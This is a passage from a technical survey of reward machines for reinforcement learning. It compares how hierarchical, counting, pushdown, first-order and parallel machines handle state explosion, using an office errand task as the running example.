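Their second theorem states that the flat machine can have exponentially more states and edges than the hierarchy as the height of the root grows. The proof constructs an example from $h$ machines with three states each. The lowest, $M_1$, waits for event $a$ and then event $b$. Every other machine $M_i$ has two consecutive edges, both of which call $M_{i-1}$ under the context "true".

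$M_2$ therefore requires $a, b, a, b$. $M_3$ requires that sequence twice, and each further level doubles the length again. If $\bar{U}^{(i)}$ is the number of states in the flattened form of $M_i$, then $\bar{U}^{(1)} = 3$ and

$$\bar{U}^{(i)} = 3 + 2\,(\bar{U}^{(i-1)} - 2) = 2\bar{U}^{(i-1)} - 1 = 2^i + 1.$$

| Levels | Written states, $3h$ | Flat states, $2^h + 1$ | Written edges, $2h$ | Flat edges, $2^h$ |
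|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 | 20 | 1,024 |

With ten levels, the agent must produce $a$ and then $b$ 512 times. A flat machine for this task needs at least 1,025 states, because anywhere from 0 to 1,024 events can remain and each number requires a different continuation. The hierarchy needs only 30 states because it works like a binary counter. The configuration records whether the first or the second edge is in progress at each of the ten levels, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 positions.

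The diagram is smaller, but there are still 1,025 configurations. An agent that learned separate values for every pair of environment state and configuration would need a table as large as the flat machine's. The hierarchy helps only if the agent reuses what it has learned about a module from one call to the next, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do when training their policies.

The example also favours hierarchies about as much as any example could, since the task is pure repetition and every machine except the root serves two calls. They also give the opposite case, in which each machine has just two states and a single edge that calls the machine below. Ten levels then need 20 written states, while the flat machine has two. Their rule of thumb is that a level of the hierarchy is worth adding when the machines above it make more calls than the level has machines.

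For small modules, this rule is too generous. A module with $n$ states adds $n$ states to a hierarchy once, but adds $n - 2$ states to a flat machine for each call. With $c$ calls, the hierarchy has fewer written states only if $c(n-2) > n$, so a three-state module needs at least four calls and a five-state module at least two. BOOK satisfies the rule of thumb because it makes four calls to two modules, but it calls PAPER and LEATHER only twice each. The hierarchy therefore has $5 + 3 + 3 = 11$ written states, while the flat machine has nine.

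The same is true of the tallest task in CraftWorld. Counting from the task descriptions and leaving out rejecting states, the cake machine and all the machines beneath it have 22 written states, while the flattened cake machine has 15. Each diagram in the hierarchy is still simpler, since the largest module has five states. For all 13 tasks together, the hierarchy is smaller. It has 52 written states, compared with 102 for separate flat machines before any merging, because machines such as PAPER and BUCKET serve several tasks. How much a hierarchy saves thus depends on how many tasks share its modules, as well as on how tall it is.

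### The errand task as a hierarchy

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues don't study the errand task, so what follows is derived from their definitions. The obvious design keeps the three-state module for each errand and adds a root that calls the modules in any order.

The root has to remember which errands are complete, because that determines which calls remain. With three errands there are $2^3 = 8$ sets of completed errands, so the root has eight states. It has three calls from the state in which nothing is complete, two from each of the three states with one errand complete, and one from each of the three states with two complete, for a total of 12. The written size is $8 + 9 = 17$ states. (As before, rejecting states are extra.)

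Flattening the hierarchy adds one halfway state for each of the 12 calls, which gives $8 + 12 = 20$ states. The errand task needs 27, so the flattened hierarchy can't be equivalent to it. It lacks the seven states in which two or more items are held at once, six with exactly two held and one with all three.

A trace shows what goes wrong. The agent picks up the coffee, picks up the mail, delivers the mail and then delivers the coffee.

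| Event | Coffee and mail in the errand task | Active machine in the hierarchy | Errands the root counts as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | not started, not started | root | none |
| coffee pick-up | held, not started | coffee module | none |
| mail pick-up | held, held | coffee module | none |
| mail recipient | held, delivered | coffee module | none |
| coffee recipient | delivered, delivered | root | coffee |

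Both items have reached their recipients, but the hierarchy records only the coffee delivery. Nothing reads the mail events while the coffee module is active, just as nothing read $\ell$ while PAPER was running. To earn the reward, the agent must fetch and deliver mail a second time, which is impossible if the office holds only one piece.

Of the 90 possible orders of pick-ups and deliveries, the hierarchy accepts only the six in which each delivery directly follows its own pick-up. An agent trained on it would learn to finish each errand before starting the next, which can be very inefficient. If all the pick-up points are at one end of a long corridor and all the recipients at the other, an agent that may overlap its errands crosses the corridor once, but the hierarchy forces it to cross five times. The agent also has to avoid walking over the mail on the way to the coffee, since that starts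 the mail errand, and no other errand counts until the agent has delivered the mail.

The hierarchy requires the designer to prioritize simultaneous events, which the errand task itself doesn't. If the coffee and the mail are in the same cell, the flat machine moves to the state in which the agent holds both. In the hierarchy, a label with both pick-ups would enable two calls, so the designer has to add a context such as "no coffee pick-up" to the call for the mail. The coffee errand then starts, and the hierarchy discards the mail pick-up.

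Only the active machine reads labels, so the ban on decorations has to be repeated in the root and in every module. The designer has to add an edge to a rejecting state from each of the root's seven unfinished states and from the *held* state of each module, ten edges in all. Every call also needs "no decoration" in its context, so that a label with both a pick-up and a decoration can't start an errand. Ten edges is fewer than the flat machine's 26, but leaving out the one in the mail module would let the agent trample decorations whenever it was carrying mail.

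When the agent can carry only one item at a time, the office task needs twenty states, and the flattened hierarchy is exactly the machine for it. But a designer who wants free interleaving can draw three correct modules and a sensible-looking root and still end up specifying a different task.

### Why no other arrangement of calls helps

A called machine can return to only one place, the state at the end of the calling edge. For the hierarchy to be correct, that state must represent one particular combination of progress. This makes it difficult to recover the missing states by redesigning the hierarchy, for example by adding a module that handles the coffee and the mail together.

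Suppose the joint module returns to a root state that means "parcel not started" once the coffee and the mail are both delivered. If the agent picks up the parcel while the module is still running, the agent will already be holding it when the module returns, so that root state will be wrong. To avoid this, the module would have to stay active and track the parcel as well.

The same thing happens with any other return point. As long as at least two errands are unfinished, the agent can skip any combination short of full completion by doing them in a different order. A module waiting for the skipped combination could then never return correctly, and the root could never accept. So every machine on the stack must then be waiting for all the errands to be completed. The stack therefore contains no information about progress, and the active machine needs a separate state for each combination.

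With $k$ errands, there are $3^k$ combinations, of which one has no unfinished errand and $2k$ have exactly one. A hierarchy equivalent to the errand task must therefore have at least $3^k - 2k - 1$ written states. For ten errands that is 59,028, compared with 59,049 progress states in the flat machine. The hierarchy with one module per errand has only 1,054 written states because it gives no credit for errands that overlap. Almost all of those states are in the root, which still doubles in size with each added errand.

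## Counters, stacks and agendas in place of states

Dividing the errand task into calls hardly shortens the diagram, because some machine still needs a state for nearly every combination of progress on the errands. A machine can have a shorter diagram if it keeps its memory outside the states, in a counter, a stack or a record of what the agent has seen. Its configuration is then the current state plus the contents of that store, so a machine with two states can have millions of configurations.

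### Counters

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, attach a fixed number $k$ of counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a whole number that cannot fall below zero. A transition depends on the current state, the label, and a zero test for each counter, which reveals only whether that counter is at zero:

$$\delta : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \times \{0,1\}^k \to (U \cup F) \times \mathbb{Z}^k$$

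The result is the next state and an amount to add to each counter, where $F$ is the set of final states. The full definition also allows silent transitions, which read no label.

In one example, an agent walks on a grid of letters. It must see A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it saw A. The number of A's changes at random from episode to episode. In state $u_0$, each A adds one to the counter. B moves the machine to $u_1$, where each C subtracts one. When the counter returns to zero, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. These two states are enough for any number of A's. A flat machine can handle the task only up to a fixed maximum number of A's. If the maximum is ten, it needs 21 states: eleven for the number of A's so far (zero to ten) and ten for the number of C's still to come.

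Bester and colleagues also set a harder task in the office, in which the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person with mail, and delivers everything. Their automaton has three non-final states and two counters, whatever the amount of mail. The equivalent flat machine needs a state for each combination of stage and counter values, and they had to write a program to generate it. They describe such machines as difficult to specify and verify, which is plausible, though they didn't test this on readers.

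Bester and colleagues' diagrams also take some care to read. Each edge is labelled with a formula, the zero-test results, the changes to the counters, and a reward. In the letter example, they explain in the text that the edge from $u_0$ to $u_1$ gives a reward of one, but the edge's label shows 0. This is probably a slip, but a reviewer would have to catch errors like it.

The short diagram alone does not help the agent, which learns over triples of environment state, machine state and counter values. To keep the number of triples finite, Bester and colleagues cap each counter at the maximum episode length times the largest increment. With two counters, increments of one and 100-step episodes, this allows up to 10,000 counter combinations for every pair of environment state and machine state, although the agent may reach only a few of them.

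In principle, counters can also replace the 27 progress states of the errand task. With two counters per errand, one that is 1 while the agent holds the item and one that is 1 after delivery, the machine needs only one non-final state. But each edge lists the zero-test results for all six counters, so this design has 124 edges, as many as the flat machine.

Counting helps more when the items are interchangeable. Suppose the agent has to bring three identical parcels to one recipient, who takes one per visit. Only the numbers of parcels held and delivered matter, which gives 10 combinations instead of 27. Ten identical parcels have 66 combinations, compared with 59,049 for ten distinct errands. A minimal flat machine shrinks by just as much, because the task itself is simpler. The counters also keep the number of edges constant as the number of parcels grows.

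*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes building reward machines from monitors written in a specification language. These monitors can also count and handle conditions with parameters, and the agent receives the monitor's state as part of its input.

### A numeric machine and its unfolding

The numeric machines of Levina and colleagues look similar to counting automata, but they serve as shorthand for the designer and the agent never learns from them directly. In an earlier version, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, used distances such as the distance to gold as numeric features. The later version allows any discrete quantity with finite bounds that only decreases. Each quantity $w$ has a goal value, and the machine sees only a feature with three possible values: $w$ has just decreased but is still above its goal,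 $w$ is at its goal, or neither. If $\mathcal{P}_{\text{Bool}}$ contains the ordinary propositions and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{num}}$ the numeric features, the transition function is

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}_{\text{Bool}}} \times 3^{\mathcal{P}_{\text{num}}} \to U \cup F.$$

In their running example, the agent must carry two boxes to a station one at a time, and $w$ is the number of boxes not yet collected. In $u_0$ the agent looks for a box. When $w$ decreases, the machine moves to $u_1$, where the agent heads for the station. On arrival, the machine returns to $u_0$ if any boxes are left. Otherwise it gives the reward and moves to the final state. The same three states would be enough for a hundred boxes.

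An agent can't learn from this machine because $u_0$ covers several different situations. If the agent has just delivered box 2 to the station, it should go to box 1 next. If it had delivered box 1 first, its cell and the machine's state would be the same, but it should go to box 2. In a table with one entry for both cases, updates from one case would keep overwriting what the agent had learned from the other. Adding the value of $w$ to the agent's input would not help, since one box is left in either case.

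Levina and colleagues therefore translate the numeric machine into an ordinary one. The translation program takes the list of boxes that $w$ stands for and creates separate states for different completion orders. For two boxes it produces seven unfinished states, including the duplicates $u_5$ and $u_6$ for carrying the last box to the station.

### Agendas and coupled states

To find such duplicates, an agenda machine gives each state a label $\langle d, T, x \rangle$. The depth $d$ is the state's distance from the initial state, the agenda $T$ is the set of subtasks that remain, and $x$ is the current objective. States with the same label are symmetric, meaning that the same values and the same best actions apply in both, so the program merges them. For two boxes it produces these states:

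| What the agent is doing | $d$ | $T$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for either box | 0 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Carrying box 1, with box 2 left | 1 | {2} | station |
| Carrying box 2, with box 1 left | 1 | {1} | station |
| Looking for box 2 | 2 | {2} | box 2 |
| Looking for box 1 | 2 | {1} | box 1 |
| Carrying the last box ($u_5$ and $u_6$) | 3 | {} | station |

In this task the depth is redundant because $T$ and $x$ already determine it. Depth matters when an objective recurs. If the agent must visit $a$, then $b$, then $a$ again, the two visits to $a$ have the same objective but depths 0 and 2.

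A coupled machine splits any state in which the agent can choose among subtasks. The initial state above becomes $\langle 0, \{1,2\}, 1\rangle$ and $\langle 0, \{1,2\}, 2\rangle$, and the agent is in both at once until it collects a box. This makes the machine larger again, but gives every state exactly one subtask. The accompanying learning algorithm, QCoRM, can therefore train one policy per subtask instead of one per state.

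For $N$ boxes, the agenda machine has $2(2^N - 1)$ unfinished states and the coupled machine has $N2^{N-1} + 2^N - 1$. With ten boxes, that is 2,046 and 6,143, too many to read comfortably in a diagram. If the numeric machine is correct and the translation program works, no one needs to read either diagram. The reviewer checks two states and a list of boxes, and trusts the program for the rest.

The errand task doesn't fit this scheme because the agent has to pick up the coffee before delivering it, whereas the subtasks that a numeric variable counts must be possible in any order. Levina and colleagues leave ordered subtasks within a numeric variable to future work. They also assume that the agent completes at most one counted subtask per step.

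### Stacks

A counter can store how many moves an agent has made, but retracing a path also requires their order. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack for tasks of this kind. Unlike the call stack of a hierarchy without recursion, this stack has no maximum height. A pushdown reward machine has a stack alphabet $\Gamma$, the set of symbols that can appear on the stack. Its transitions have the form

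$$\delta_u(u, L, z) = (u', \zeta).$$

When the machine is in state $u$, reads label $L$ and has the symbol $z$ on top of its stack, it moves to state $u'$ and replaces $z$ with the string $\zeta$, which may be empty. The reward also depends on $u$, $L$ and $z$. To keep the machine deterministic, the definition forbids a silent transition wherever a transition that reads a label is also possible.

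In one maze example, the agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by reversing the path it took. The machine has four states: one for the way out, one for the way back, one for a wrong move and one for success. On the way out, the machine pushes each move onto the stack. On the way back, the agent must make the opposite of the move on top of the stack, and the machine then removes that move.

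| Label | Stage afterwards | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| {right} | way out | right |
| {right} | way out | right, right |
| {up, treasure} | way back | up, right, right |
| {down} | way back | right, right |
| {left} | way back | right |
| {left, exit} | success | empty |

There are four possible moves at each step, so ten moves out can leave over a million different stacks. A flat machine for paths of up to ten moves would need a state for each possible path on the way out and another for each on the way back, or about 2.8 million in total. (Walls would rule out many of these in a particular maze.)

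Varricchione and colleagues define two kinds of policy. A full policy sees the whole stack, and a top-$k$ policy sees only the top $k$ symbols. Suppose an episode lasts $n$ steps, a transition pushes at most $m$ symbols, and at most $e$ silent transitions that push symbols can occur in a row. The stack then holds at most $nm(e+1)$ symbols. The number of possible stacks, by which the policy's table grows, is at most

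$$\sum_{i=0}^{nm(e+1)} |\Gamma|^i,$$

which is on the order of $|\Gamma|^{nm(e+1)}$ if there are at least two stack symbols. For a top-$k$ policy, the sum stops at $i = k$, so the growth is on the order of $|\Gamma|^k$ and doesn't depend on the length of the episode. With a single stack symbol, the stack is just a counter, and the numbers fall to $nm(e+1) + 1$ and $k + 1$. In the maze, a top-1 policy has to distinguish only five cases, namely the four directions and an empty stack.

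### When the top of the stack is enough

The agent in the maze loses nothing by seeing only the top symbol, since that symbol determines the next move back. For the general case, Varricchione and colleagues give a test that groups situations by environment state, machine state and top $k$ symbols, then compares their optimal values and actions when the whole stack is visible. If all the situations within each group have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions, the best policy that sees only the top $k$ symbols is as good as the best policy that sees the whole stack.

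This test is stricter than necessary, because the proof requires only one action that is optimal throughout the group. An agent that doubled back on the way to the treasure has a longer path to retrace than one that went straight there. With a discount factor below 1, the two situations have different values even if the same symbol is on top, so the maze can fail the test even though the best move is the same in both. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving the task with the full stack (up to some maximum height), which a top-$k$ policy is supposed to avoid.

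In some tasks, the agent needs to see more than the top of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues construct one in which the stack holds between one and five paint stains, and the agent must ask for the right amount of soap. An agent that sees only the top two symbols can't tell two stains from five. They trained agents that saw between one and five symbols, and only the one that saw all five behaved optimally.

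The top-1 agent learned the task in all three mazes (5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells), while the full-stack agent succeeded only in the smallest. Of two agents with counting automata, one succeeded in the smallest maze and the other in none. The counting automaton stores the path as a base-4 number, which it can build only by repeated small additions. This takes exponentially many operations, and Varricchione and colleagues think many episodes hit their time limit as a result.

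The number of configurations grows with any choice of counters, because after $n$ moves a machine that can check the return path must be in a different configuration for each possible path. Varricchione and colleagues derive a lower bound of $2^n$ counter combinations from a simpler two-symbol task, in which the second half of a string must reverse the first. The number of configurations of a full stack grows just as quickly. The top-1 agent does better because it ignores most of the stack, even though the machine still stores all of it.

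Their comparison is therefore a little unfair to counters. In the letter task, which they also ran, the top-1 agent in effect saw only whether the stack was empty, while the counting agents saw the exact count. The counting agent that learned from simulated experience did about as well as the top-1 agent, but the one that used ordinary learning did not. They didn't try an agent that saw only the result of the zero test, which would have had the same information as the top-1 agent.

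A stack also doesn't help when the agent can interleave errands freely. If the agent picks up the coffee and then the mail, the coffee is underneath the mail on the stack. If the agent then delivers the coffee first, the machine can't remove it without losing the mail. The designer could store the combined progress on all the errands as a single stack symbol, but would need 27 symbols and just as many edges as before.

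### Quantifiers

Flat machines are sometimes large because they have to name every object. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, label edges with first-order formulas, which can refer to all objects of a kind. In their grid of coloured checkpoints, one task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. A first-order reward machine needs three edges for this:

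$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\ \forall X.\,\text{yellow}(X)\ } u_1 \xrightarrow{\ \exists X.\,\text{blue}(X)\ } u_2 \xrightarrow{\ \text{goal}\ } u_A$$

The "exists" edge replaces a list of alternatives, one for each blue checkpoint. The "for all" edge saves more, since it replaces the separate states needed to record every possible set of yellow checkpoints visited so far. If the agent only had to visit ten yellow checkpoints and then the goal, a flat machine would need 1,024 nonterminal states, while the first-order machine would need two.

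An agent can't visit all the yellow checkpoints in a single step, so the machine keeps a buffer of everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. The "for all" formula becomes true once every yellow checkpoint appears in the buffer, in any order. The machine empties the buffer when it leaves the state. Ardon and colleagues give the agent this memory by adding one bit per relevant object to its input. Ten checkpoints have $2^{10}$ possible bit patterns, so there are as many configurations as the flat machine has states.

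An algorithm can infer the shorter machine faster. For the task of visiting two yellow checkpoints and the goal, inference took 1.0 second for the first-order machine and 16.3 seconds for the flat one. For a longer task, it took 12.8 seconds for the first-order machine, while the search for a flat one timed out after an hour.

Quantifiers alone do not specify the errand task correctly. A single edge that requires all the pick-ups and all the recipients accepts all 720 orders of the six events, including those in which the agent meets a recipient empty-handed, because the buffer ignores order. With two edges, one for all the pick-ups followed by one for all the recipients, the machine accepts only 36 of the 90 valid orders, because it does not count a delivery made before the last pick-up. A single edge would work if the labelling function output "delivered" only when the agent had been carrying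 the item, but the labelling function would then have to store what the agent is holding.

### Does a single state give the agent any guidance?

Levina and colleagues object that a first-order machine has only one state for any number of unordered subtasks and so gives no guidance on completing them. They say much the same of their own numeric machines, which is one reason they unfold them.

Ardon and colleagues give the agent one bit per checkpoint, which is the same information as an agenda, so the objection is wrong if it means that the agent can't tell what is left to do. The agent can learn a different route for each set of remaining checkpoints, and therefore the best order.

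But the objection holds for intermediate feedback. Ardon and colleagues give their agents a bonus for getting closer to the accepting state, measured in edges of the machine. In a flat machine with six yellow checkpoints and a goal, each new checkpoint reduces this distance by one, from seven to one. In the first-order machine, the distance stays at two until the agent has found all six, so the first five earn no bonus. The agent must also learn a single policy that covers every pattern of bits, instead of a separate policy for each checkpoint.

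This didn't prevent learning in the tasks Ardon and colleagues tried. Their agents learned to visit four and six yellow checkpoints from scratch. They learned faster when they started from policies trained on two checkpoints, but with six the gain was marginal if every policy was retrained rather than just the one for the checkpoints. The number of patterns doubles with each added checkpoint, so six is too few to show how the method scales. Neither group has compared first-order machines with agenda or coupled machines.

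### What the reader has to work out

The counts below follow from the definitions and leave out final states.

| Device and task | Written states | Configurations | What the reader must track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting automaton, up to 10 A's | 2 | 21 | The current count |
| Numeric machine, 10 boxes | 2 | 2,046 | Which boxes are left |
| Agenda machine, 10 boxes | 2,046 | 2,046 | Nothing beyond the current state |
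| Coupled machine, 10 boxes | 6,143 | 2,046 | Which states the agent occupies together |
| Pushdown machine, up to 10 moves out | 2 | about 2.8 million | The path so far |
| First-order machine, 10 checkpoints and a goal | 2 | 1,024 | Which checkpoints the agent has seen since entering the state |

In a flat diagram, a reviewer can find the state reached after three A's and check what happens next. In the counting automaton, one edge covers many such situations, and a mistake in it may show up only much later. If the edge for B wrongly subtracted one from the counter, the machine would require one C too few, even though $u_1$, where the error takes effect, would look correct.

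A similar mistake is possible in the maze. The agent's last move out and the treasure appear in the same label, so the edge to the "way back" state must also push that move onto the stack. If the designer forgets this, the machine will require a return path that is one move short. A reviewer would probably notice the error only by working through an example with the stack written out.

The reader of a first-order machine has to remember when the buffer empties. For example, if the task is to visit a blue checkpoint and then all the yellow ones, a yellow checkpoint visited before the blue one doesn't count. The reader also has to know which objects "all" refers to. Ardon and colleagues take the set of objects from the recorded traces when they infer a machine, so the requirement would omit any yellow checkpoint that appears in no trace, and the formula on the edge would look the same.

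In a flat machine, a program can follow the edges to check whether the accepting state is reachable. No general method can do this for counting automata with two or more counters, because two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. If episode length is limited, a program can again check reachability by going through the configurations one by one, though there may be many.

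## Reward machines that run side by side

In a hierarchy of reward machines, a module misses every event that occurs while another module is active, so the hierarchy for the errand task gives no credit for overlapping errands. The alternative is to run all the modules at once and let each read every label. The configuration is then a vector with one state per module, and a program can update the entries one by one without building the product automaton.

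If the agent picks up and delivers the mail while it is still holding the coffee, the mail module now registers both events, and both deliveries count. With three errands, nine written states represent 27 configurations, and with ten errands, 30 states represent 59,049. Each module has two edges, so ten errands need 20 edges, while the flat machine needs nearly ten million. The ban on decorations becomes a fourth module with two states and one edge, whereas the hierarchy needed ten edges across four machines.

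The number of configurations is the same as before, so an agent that stores its values in a table still needs as many entries. The diagrams also don't specify what happens when several modules respond to the same event or how their rewards combine into a single reward.

### Which modules move

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define parallel composition for machines that read one event at a time instead of a label. Each machine $i$ has its own set of events $\Sigma_i$, so an event may concern only one of the machines. As in the product construction, the states are pairs. If $u_i'$ is the state that machine $i$ reaches from $u_i$ on event $e$, the pair $(u_1, u_2)$ changes as follows:

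| Event $e$ belongs to | Who must have a transition for it | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| both $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ | both machines | $(u_1', u_2')$ |
| only $\Sigma_1$ | machine 1 | $(u_1', u_2)$ |
| only $\Sigma_2$ | machine 2 | $(u_1, u_2')$ |

If a required transition is missing, the composition has no transition for $e$ either.

A private event belongs to a single machine and moves only that machine, while a shared event moves both machines or neither. The definition extends to more than two machines by composing them one at a time.

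Corazza and colleagues use a slightly different rule. If only one machine has a transition for an event, that machine moves alone, even if the event belongs to both.

In the errand task with separate recipients, the errands have no events in common, so the two rules agree. They disagree when all items go to one desk, so the same diagrams then describe two different tasks. Suppose the agent reaches the desk with the coffee but hasn't fetched the mail. The coffee module has a transition for "desk", but the mail module, still in *not started*, has none. Corazza and colleagues' rule lets the agent deliver the coffee. Under Neary and colleagues' rule, neither module moves, so the agent can only deliver everything in one visit.

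A designer could fix this under the stricter rule by adding a "desk" edge to the mail module from *not started* back to itself. The *delivered* state would need one too, but Neary and colleagues allow no outgoing transitions from a final state. They wrote their rule for teams, where it makes more sense. If two robots have to press a button together, the press should count for both or for neither.

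### One reward from several machines

Neary and colleagues' composition gives a reward of 1 once all the machines have reached a final state. This suits the errand task, but the agent receives no feedback until the third delivery.

Another option is to let each module pay its own reward. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, add up the rewards with a weight $w_i$ for each of $m$ machines:

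$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \delta_r^i(u_i, u_i').$$

This sum gives the agent feedback after every delivery, but it may also change the task. Suppose the office is one long corridor. The coffee machine is four steps to the left of the starting point, and the coffee's recipient is one step further left. The mail and the parcel are 20 steps to the right of the starting point, and their recipients are at the starting point. Each delivery gives a reward of 1, which is discounted to $0.95^t$ if it comes at step $t$.

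| Order | Coffee delivered | Mail and parcel delivered | Value if each delivery pays | Value if only completion pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee first | step 5 | step 50 | 0.93 | 0.077 |
| Coffee last | step 45 | step 40 | 0.36 | 0.099 |

An agent rewarded only on completion delivers the coffee last and finishes five steps sooner than an agent rewarded for each delivery, which starts with the coffee because that errand is quick. If each episode ends after 47 steps, fetching the coffee first leaves too little time for the other two errands, but it is still worth 0.77, more than twice the value of completing all three. The agent rewarded for each delivery therefore learns to deliver only the coffee, even though it could have completed all three errands.

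Without discounting, the sum would work here, because three deliveries are worth more than one. With discounting, the designer can raise the weights on the mail and the parcel, but in this corridor both have to exceed about 2.6. If the two items were 30 steps away and the limit were 67 steps, the weights would have to exceed 8. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how long each errand takes, which the agent was supposed to learn.

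Summing the modules' rewards also makes the module for the decorations useless as it stands, because that module has no reward to add. It has to end the episode or give a penalty, and the designer must also choose the size of any penalty.

Designers can use such numbers to set priorities. In a driving simulation, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues balance three competing goals (avoiding collisions, driving fast and keeping right) by adjusting the rewards and penalties on a machine's edges. Changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane changed how often the car kept right. But a weight that puts one goal first in one layout may not do so in another, as the corridor shows.

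### A vector in the agent's input

The agent has to know the state of every module, and the simplest way to provide this is to add the vector to its observation. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues do this and train a single neural network on the environment state and the vector. If each module state has its own input, the number of extra inputs equals the written size, so each errand adds only three.

Their events come from formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes how real-valued quantities such as position change over time. In one experiment, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. It must also drive the cart to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. The first machine gives a reward of 1 per step at the start, 2 per step after the cart has reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents settled near A, where they could collect 2 per step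 without risking the pole falling on the way to B.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a second machine that ends the episode if the agent is stuck, which they express as

$$\Diamond_{[100,200]}\, \Box_{[0,300]}\, (x < 0).$$

The formula is true if the cart stays to the left of the centre for 300 steps, starting at some step between 100 and 200. All ten training runs reached an average return of about 3,000 with this machine, while some ended at about 800 without it. The formula can't become true before step 400, so an agent that stays near A loses at most the last fifth of its episode, which was enough to change what it learned.

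This is a good example of what separate modules make easy, since adding the second machine required no change to the first. But it provides little evidence about state explosion, because the two machines together have only a few configurations, and the other two experiments use one machine each. In one of these, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door in a 12 by 12 grid. Agents with the machine's state in their input averaged 27 steps, compared with 926 for agents without a machine, but a flat machine would have helped them just as much.

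A short input vector also doesn't guarantee that the network learns efficiently. Ideally, an agent that learns to deliver coffee while holding mail would deliver it equally well without the mail. A network may generalise in this way, but the method doesn't ensure that it will.

### Networks that read the automata themselves

An agent can use a vector of states only for the modules it was trained on, so it has to be retrained when a new errand is added. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving the network the automata themselves. A task is a set of automata that must all accept. The agent receives a reward of 1 when they do, and −1 if any of them reaches a state from which it can no longer accept.

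The network processes the task in four steps:

1. It treats each automaton as a graph, with an extra node for every transition that lists the events that trigger it. The edges point backwards, so that information flows from the goal to the current state.
2. It connects the current state of each automaton to a single node marked "AND".
3. Neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange information. The AND node ends up with 32 numbers that summarise the whole task, and the policy receives these along with its observation.
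4. After each action, a program moves every automaton to its new current state, minimises it, and the network encodes the set again.

The graph grows with the sum of the modules' sizes, so the network does not have to process their product. But the network must learn how the automata interact and compress the result into 32 numbers.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues first trained this encoder in a trivial environment where the agent picks the next event. The training tasks were random sets of up to five automata with up to ten states each. The encoder then succeeded on nearly 100% of sets of up to ten automata with one stage each, and on nearly 90% of sets of up to five automata with up to five stages each. Test set sizes were also random, so half of the sets of "up to ten" contained no more automata than the encoder had seen in training. Three errands fall well within this range. Ten errands, each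 with a pick-up and a delivery, would combine many automata with more than one stage each, which neither test covered.

The encoder also helped in a 7 by 7 grid of letters, where the agent must move around to trigger events. Policies that used the pretrained encoder without changing it completed over 95% of their tasks. Policies that had to learn the encoding and the environment at the same time barely learned anything. In another test, a policy trained only on sets of one-stage tasks completed 90% of the tasks in the full range.

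These success rates do not guarantee success on a particular set of automata. A reviewer can check each automaton and still not know whether the agent will handle the combination. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a method for learning provably correct encodings, from which an agent can in principle learn an optimal policy. As in the earlier work, the method trains the encoder in advance and then freezes it.

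### Dividing a task among several agents

Parallel machines are a natural fit for teams, since each agent can have a machine of its own. Neary and colleagues start from a flat machine for the whole team and derive the agents' machines from it. In their example, three agents have to get the first of them to a goal:

- Agent 1 presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach a green button.
- Agent 2 presses the green button, which lets agent 3 reach a red one.
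- Agents 2 and 3 stand on the red button together, which lets agent 1 reach the goal.

The team machine has eight states. To derive an agent's machine, called a projection, the designer first decides which events the agent can observe. An algorithm then does the rest:

1. Merge any two states connected by an event that the agent can't observe.
2. If two merged states have transitions for the same observable event, merge the states they lead to. Repeat until nothing changes.
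3. Mark a merged state as final if it contains a final state of the team machine.

Agent 1 observes the yellow button, the red button and the goal. All states between the yellow and red button presses merge into one, so its machine is a chain of four states in which the agent presses yellow, waits for red and then goes to the goal. By the same rules, agent 2 gets a machine with five states and agent 3 gets one with four.

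That makes 13 written states instead of eight, so dividing the machine doesn't shorten the description. The designer also still needs the flat machine, because the projections are computed from it. If three agents shared the errand task, one errand each, projection would turn the 27 progress states into the familiar three-state modules, but someone would first have to produce the 27 states.

Giving each agent its own reward machine shrinks the learning problem. Neary and colleagues estimate that a central controller for three agents on their 10 by 10 grid would have to store about two billion values. With separate machines, each agent learns only about its own position, five actions and machine, so the three agents together store at most 6,500 values.

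Each agent trains alone. Whenever it would need a teammate, the program simulates the teammate's cooperation with probability 0.3 at each step. In a task where two agents had to meet before going to separate goals, this method was more than ten times faster than a central controller and about as fast as a hierarchical method. With ten agents, it was the only method tested that learned the task in the time allowed.

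### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Separate training is only useful if the team succeeds whenever each agent completes its own part. To check this, Neary and colleagues compose the projections again and test whether the result is *bisimilar* to the team machine. Two machines are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that:

- the initial states match;
- a final state only ever matches a final state;
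- from matching states, any event that moves one machine also moves the other, and the new states match again.

If the test succeeds, a sequence of events completes the team task exactly when each agent's share of the events completes that agent's machine. The test takes time proportional to the number of events multiplied by the number of states in both machines. One of those machines is the composition of the agents' machines, so the test reintroduces the product that dividing the task was meant to avoid.

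The result also gives bounds on the team's success rate. If agent $i$ completes its part with probability $V_i$ when the whole team is acting, the team's probability $V$ satisfies

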